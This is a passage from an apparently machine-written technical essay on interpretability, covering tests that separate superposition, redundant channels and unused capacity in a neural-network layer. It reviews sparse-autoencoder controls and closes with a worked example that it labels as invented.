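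The difference affects some of the audit's main results. For features that are always active, the audit reports that every feature has its own dimension, even with 160 features in 20 dimensions. Standard capacities can't add up to more than 20, so at most 22 features could exceed the audit's threshold of 0.9. The audit's formula can put all 160 above it because training on dense features tends towards the PCA solution, where the frame operator is the identity. The formula then gives exactly 1 for every feature, however much the features overlap.

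It also casts doubt on diffuse sharing, which Bal presents as a possible third arrangement. With 160 features in 20 dimensions, each active on 1% of inputs, the audit's formula gives about 0.08 for every feature. This is below the threshold for possibly missing features, but their average squared length is 1.40, so the network clearly represents them. Multiplying 0.08 by 1.40 converts it to the standard measure and gives 0.11, close to the 20/160, or 0.125, that a tight frame would give. The network has probably just spread its features almost evenly, as theory predicts.

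The standard formula still has a smaller flaw. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1 whatever its length, so one too weak to be read through any noise can look perfectly represented. Pertl and colleagues' measures have the same flaw because they scale all directions to length 1, which is why their minimum scores for recall and AUC are necessary. Bal's advice to report the lengths alongside the dimensionality is sound with either formula.

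In the same audit, Bal also trained toy networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where the best solution gives every feature its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features appeared to be in superposition when each was active on 5% of inputs, and about 82% when each was active on 1%. After 8,000 steps, none did, and the reconstruction error was close to zero. The percentages are approximate because they come from the audit's own formula, but the overlap clearly disappeared with more training.

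Rare features take longer to separate because the network gets a useful training signal about a feature only when that feature is active. A feature that appears in 1 of every 100 inputs gets a fifth as much training as one that appears in 1 of every 20. Overlap in a wide layer can therefore be left over from the random starting weights, even if the layer has enough dimensions and gains nothing from sharing them. Measuring overlap at several points in training would help show whether it is left over, since leftover overlap should keep falling.

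## Which tests separate the explanations in a given layer?

Six tests, run in order, can separate redundancy, unused capacity and superposition in a particular layer. Removing channels and directions shows which ones the network can do without. Testing for superposition also requires counting the recoverable features and intervening on them to see whether the network uses them.

A useful first step is to rule out outlier channels and small samples as causes of the low effective rank, and to count the used dimensions at a stated cutoff, because effective rank can be lower than that count.

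| Test | Redundant channels | Unused capacity | Superposition | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find silent channels, then regress each of the others on the rest | Groups of channels predict one another | Some channels are silent | No prediction of its own | Low rank alone makes active channels predictable |
| 2. Remove single channels, then groups | Loss rises only when a whole group goes | Loss never rises | Losing a group harms more features than the group has dimensions | Rotated features also spread the harm |
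| 3. Delete low-variance directions | Little change if they hold only noise | No change, even on rare inputs | Many kinds of rare input get worse | A rare feature with its own direction has the same effect |
| 4. Retrain at a smaller width | Similar loss, perhaps less tolerance of noise | Similar loss on all inputs | Rare inputs get worse, or features pack more tightly | Narrow networks can be harder to train |
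| 5. Count recoverable features | At most one per used dimension | At most one per used dimension | Can exceed one per used dimension | Duplicates, correlated features and incomplete lists |
| 6. Intervene on the features | Only editing all the copies has the full effect | Edits to unused directions do nothing | Edits work, with side effects on overlapping features | An SAE entry can stay inactive when its feature is present |

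### Predicting and removing channels

A channel is silent if its variance stays at the level of rounding error on a broad set of inputs. For the remaining channels, fit a linear regression of each one on all the others, using half of the documents, and score it on the other half. If C is the covariance matrix of these channels and has an inverse, the share of channel i's variance that the others explain is

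$$R_i^2=1-\frac{1}{C_{ii}\,(C^{-1})_{ii}}.$$

The formula contains only covariances, so, as shown earlier, it can't reveal superposition. Low rank also guarantees a high R² for at least some channels. If 256 channels are active and the activations span only 80 dimensions, there are 176 independent linear relations among the channels, however many features they carry. A high R² therefore confirms that channels are redundant but isn't evidence against superposition.

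The result is more informative when no active channel can be predicted from the others. If 176 channels are silent and the other 80 meet this condition, the silent channels explain the low rank. They may still matter on inputs outside the sample.

Setting a channel to its mean may raise the loss even when another channel carries the same information. Suppose two channels both carry x, which has mean zero, and the next layer adds them with a weight of ½ each. Setting one channel to its mean halves the signal, whereas replacing it with its prediction from the remaining channels keeps the signal intact. Both replacements are worth measuring, because the first tests whether the network still performs well without the channel, and the second tests whether the rest of the layer still holds the information.

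If R² is close to 1, a channel's predicted value is almost identical to its original value, so replacing that one channel with its prediction can't raise the loss much. Removing a whole group of mutually predictable channels is more informative, because it should raise the loss if the channels are copies but not if they are unused.

Some layers have no separate groups of channels because every channel mixes all the used directions. An experimenter can instead remove random sets of channels of increasing size. The loss should stay the same until fewer channels remain than there are used dimensions, with or without superposition. A small change in average accuracy can also hide the fact that rare features were lost, as in the pruning experiments described earlier.

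### Deleting directions and retraining

Researchers can test the low-variance directions by replacing the activations' component along each one with its mean, then measuring the change in loss on all inputs and, separately, on rare ones.

If a feature is present on one input in 10,000, and losing it raises the loss by 2 on those inputs, the average loss rises by only 0.0002. We can detect this by measuring the loss separately on rare inputs, chosen from categories set beforehand, such as an uncommon language. Without labels, we can use the 0.1% of inputs with the largest components along the deleted directions. Any large change to the activations can raise the loss, so we also need to test random changes of the same size on those inputs and compare the results.

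Variance is a poor guide to what the network uses. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that split a language model's representation of a concept into two parts. One part was a sparse combination of directions chosen for their effect on the model's output, and it accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping this part for another concept's put the other concept among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. It tested parts of concept vectors rather than a layer's principal directions, but it shows why deleting a low-variance component can affect the model's output.

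A direction can also have high variance but little functional importance. Braun and colleagues (2024) found that the direction with the most variance at one site had no functional effect at token positions after the first. An ordinary SAE used 593 dictionary entries for it, while an SAE trained to preserve the network's behaviour used two.

If deleting the weak directions worsens performance on rare inputs, those directions carry information the network uses. They could carry one rare feature each or many features in superposition. If performance drops on more independent kinds of input than there are deleted directions, that suggests superposition, but confirming it requires counting the features.

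Training new networks from scratch at different widths tests whether the task needs the layer's full width. The widths to compare are the layer's effective rank, its number of used dimensions and its original width. Each width needs several random seeds and a separately tuned learning rate. If a narrow network matches the original on both common and rare inputs, the task doesn't need the extra channels.

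Success in training a narrower network doesn't rule out superposition in either network, and failure may only reflect training difficulty. For example, if the original network stored 400 features in 80 used dimensions, one with 64 channels might store the same 400, raising the density from 5 to 6.25 features per dimension.

### Counting recoverable features

Counting features requires a list of candidates, a tolerance ε and a class of decoders, all fixed before looking at the results. The steps are:

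1. Project the activations onto the used subspace.
2. Train one decoder for the whole list on half of the documents, and compute each feature's R² on the other half.
3. Estimate the feature directions by regressing the activations on all the feature values together.
4. Drop any feature whose value the other features' values predict closely.
5. Count the features that have an R² of at least 1 − ε and whose directions overlap another counted feature's.

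The packing degree introduced earlier is the largest such count divided by the number of channels. It is worth reporting alongside the number of distinct recoverable features per used dimension. A packing degree below 1 needs careful interpretation because estimated directions are never exactly perpendicular, so a strict reading would count nearly every recoverable feature as overlapping. A reasonable rule is to count an overlap only if it appears at a similar size in two separate halves of the data.

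A probe's weight vector is a poor substitute for the feature's direction, because the best linear readout also reduces interference from other features and so can point in a different direction. This is why step 3 predicts activations from features rather than features from activations.

Separating the explanations requires both linear and non-linear decoders. Shi and colleagues find that the width needed to recover every combination of k active features grows nearly as k² for a linear decoder, but roughly in proportion to k for a decoder that searches for a sparse solution. If linear decoders recover few features and non-linear ones recover more features than the layer has dimensions in use, the layer has non-linear superposition.

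Testing for rare features also takes a lot of data. If a feature is active on one input in 10,000, a test needs about a million inputs to include 100 positive examples.

An SAE can suggest candidate features, but its activations can't serve as the true feature values. The SAE computes them from the layer's activations, so a decoder that copies the SAE's encoder would recover them perfectly. To avoid this circularity, researchers can write a description of each candidate feature, use it to label new inputs without looking at the activations, and test whether a decoder recovers those labels from the layer's activations.

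SAEs can also miss most of the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity, and counted a feature as found if a dictionary entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

Finding few features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is weak evidence against superposition, because SAEs can miss most of the features present. In synthetic data where some features were much rarer than others, four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the other three found 7 to 9%, nearly all among the most frequent. When all features were equally frequent, TopK found 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, a related design, found only three of 3,200. Counting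 the features BatchTopK found would have given an estimate of 0.03 features per dimension, when the data had 32.

### Gaussian data as a control

A high count needs controls too. One is the Gaussian control mentioned earlier, which replaces the activations with Gaussian vectors that have the same mean μ and covariance C:

$$x=\mu+C^{1/2}z,$$

where z is a vector of independent standard normal values. Any count that is equally high on these vectors could come from the spectrum alone. The same SAE settings should go into both runs.

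Shi and colleagues review a comparison in which Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows. According to the fitted curves, doubling the dictionary removes about 16% of the reducible error on GPT-2 activations but only about 3% on Gaussian data of the same dimension. Real activations therefore have structure that a larger dictionary can capture. That structure need not be superposition, because rare, orthogonal features also differ from Gaussian data. The comparison is even weaker after a ReLU, which makes real activations non-negative, unlike Gaussian data.

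An SAE's success at reconstructing a layer's activations sparsely doesn't establish that the layer stores sparse features, because a random non-linear layer can apparently make even Gaussian inputs easy to reconstruct this way. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) built toy data from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, along with Gaussian data that had the same mean and standard deviation but not the same full covariance. SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the sparse data than to reconstruct the Gaussian data equally well. The difference was much smaller after both datasets passed through an untrained two-layer network.

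### An untrained network as a control

Running the same tests on an untrained copy of the network shows which results depend on training. Heap and colleagues did this for Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used copies with the original starting weights and copies with random weights that had the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. Matching the mean and variance keeps the activations on a more realistic scale.

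The SAEs had 64 times as many entries as the layer had channels, with 32 active at a time. A language model described 100 entries from each SAE, then judged which tokens fitted the descriptions. In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, though the gap was larger in the smallest models than in the largest. When each token received a new random input vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

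In random networks, most entries responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas in trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. An average description score doesn't show this difference because a description such as "the word *papers*" is easy to verify.

A random network can have superposition, since it can preserve overlap already present in its inputs. Comparing a trained network with a random one therefore shows whether training produced the features, but not whether they overlap.

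Comparison with an untrained model is more decisive when the properties that the features should capture are known. Shi and colleagues describe work by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) on a transformer trained on chess moves, where the true value of each property can be read from the board. The best SAEs scored 0.48 for covering board properties, compared with 0.11 on an untrained transformer. For reconstructing the whole board, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01.

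Probes need the same check. In that study, probes on an untrained model scored 0.89 for whether castling was still allowed, because the move number and the text of the moves largely reveal this. Board reconstruction from an early layer scored 0.52, but only 0.01 once the researchers excluded pieces still on their starting squares. Another control is to train the probe on random labels, one for each distinct word. If the probe scores well on these, it can memorise words, so a good score on the real labels would be weak evidence about the feature.

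### SAEs with nearly random directions

Another control keeps the trained network but restricts what the SAE can learn. Korznikov and colleagues froze either the decoder, which holds the dictionary directions, or the encoder, which determines when each entry is active. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

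The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 entries active per token. The probing score is the accuracy of reading a concept from the single best entry, where guessing gives 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing SAE entries alters one fact in the model's output without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
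| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated description scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these metrics can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

However, no single frozen version matches the trained SAE on every metric. The paper's main comparison uses the best frozen version for each metric. Across 30 comparisons in two models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, in 21 for probing and in 20 for editing.

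The soft-frozen directions are not fully random, because training can turn them toward features. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its own starting direction, which is the limit. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder is therefore the cleaner control, and it did much worse on reconstruction and editing.

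In a layer with low effective rank, a frozen dictionary of random directions may fail simply because most of each direction lies outside the subspace the layer uses, as with the attention SAEs described earlier. Drawing the directions from a Gaussian with the layer's covariance avoids this problem. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, this raised the variance explained by the frozen decoder from 0.43 to 0.57.

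These results set a baseline for a feature count. If a frozen dictionary yields as many candidates that pass the independent-label test as a trained one, the learned directions did not produce the count. The candidates may still be real features, since the layer's activations and the decoder are the same in both cases.

### Does the network use the features?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, cautions researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network. Researchers can test whether later layers use a feature by removing it from inputs that contain it, adding it to inputs that don't, and measuring the effect on the relevant output. They can then compare that effect with the effect of random changes of the same size within the used subspace.

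Overlap predicts specific side effects. Adding an amount t along the unit direction wᵢ changes the reading along wⱼ by

$$t\,\langle w_i,w_j\rangle.$$

Moving a layer's activations a distance t along one feature's direction also changes the reading along another feature's direction, by t times the cosine of the angle between them. This side effect is zero if the features are perpendicular and −t/2 if they lie at 120° to each other, though a later ReLU may remove it. Side effects that match the measured overlaps support the estimated directions. If the channels are copies of each other, the edit must change every copy, because changing only one leaves much of the signal in place.

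Testing both removal and addition is important because removal alone can wrongly suggest that a direction doesn't matter. In five of the opposite-direction pairs described earlier, Bal found that removing the shared dictionary entry had no effect on the feature for which it was never active. Pushing the activations along the same entry, with the correct sign, still changed that feature's output.

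Interventions through an SAE also need the frozen control, because the soft-frozen version matched the trained one on editing. A narrower task separates trained from frozen SAEs better. Shi and colleagues report that Makelov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few SAE edits could control which of two names GPT-2 small used to complete a sentence. A frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries.

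### An invented layer with 256 channels

The following layer and all its results are invented. It has 256 channels and an effective rank of 64. Its activations have a standard deviation of 1 along 56 strong directions and 0.1 along 24 weak ones, with no variance in the other 176. The layer therefore uses 80 dimensions, but the weak directions hold only 0.4% of the variance.

Suppose we test 500 independently labelled candidate features and require an R² of at least 0.9. Each column below gives a possible set of results for a layer with this spectrum.

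| Test | Copies | Silence | Packing | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Channels | 80 groups of three or four copies | 176 silent, 80 unpredictable | All predictable, no separate groups | 96 silent, 80 pairs of copies |
| 2. Removal that raises the loss | A whole group | Any of 56 channels | Any set that leaves fewer than 80 | Both channels in a pair |
| 3. Rare inputs harmed by deleting weak directions | 24 kinds | None | 120 kinds | 144 kinds |
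| 4. Retrained network | Same loss at 80 channels | Same loss at 64 channels | Same loss at 80 channels | Same loss at 80 channels |
| 5. Features found by linear decoder | 80 | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| 5. Features found by non-linear decoder | 80 | 56 | 400 | 200 |
| 5. Features per used dimension | 1 | 0.7 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6. Edits that change the output | All copies of a feature | The 56 features only | All 400, with side effects | All 200, with side effects for 144 |

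**Copies.** These results support redundancy. The 80 features are nearly perpendicular, and there is no sign of superposition among the candidates. Retraining shows that 80 channels are enough for the task under normal conditions. The copies still protect the original network, which can lose any single channel without losing a feature. Whether they are also unused capacity depends on whether that protection matters.

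The low effective rank in this layer reflects unused capacity. The network can do the task without the 176 silent channels or the 24 that carry the weak directions, so 200 of the 256 channels are spare. The task uses 56 directions, slightly fewer than the effective rank of 64.

This layer has superposition because it holds 400 features in 256 channels, a packing degree of about 1.6. It uses only 80 dimensions, so it has five features per used dimension. If the same procedure recovers only 40 of the features from an untrained copy, training made most of the others recoverable. The channels are also redundant, since 80 of them determine the rest, but that follows from the low rank and doesn't weaken the case for superposition. The network retrained with 80 channels has the same loss, but if it still holds all 400 features, it has five per channel.

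In the **mixture** case, all three explanations hold. There are 96 unused channels, and 80 of the other 160 are copies. The strong directions hold 56 perpendicular features, while the 24 weak ones hold 144 features in superposition, or six per dimension. The packing degree is only 144/256, or 0.56, because it divides the number of overlapping features by the total number of channels. If the 144 features each have a size of 1, each is active on about one input in 600. Keeping only the directions that explain most of the variance would discard this superposition, as in the earlier example with 990 sparse features.
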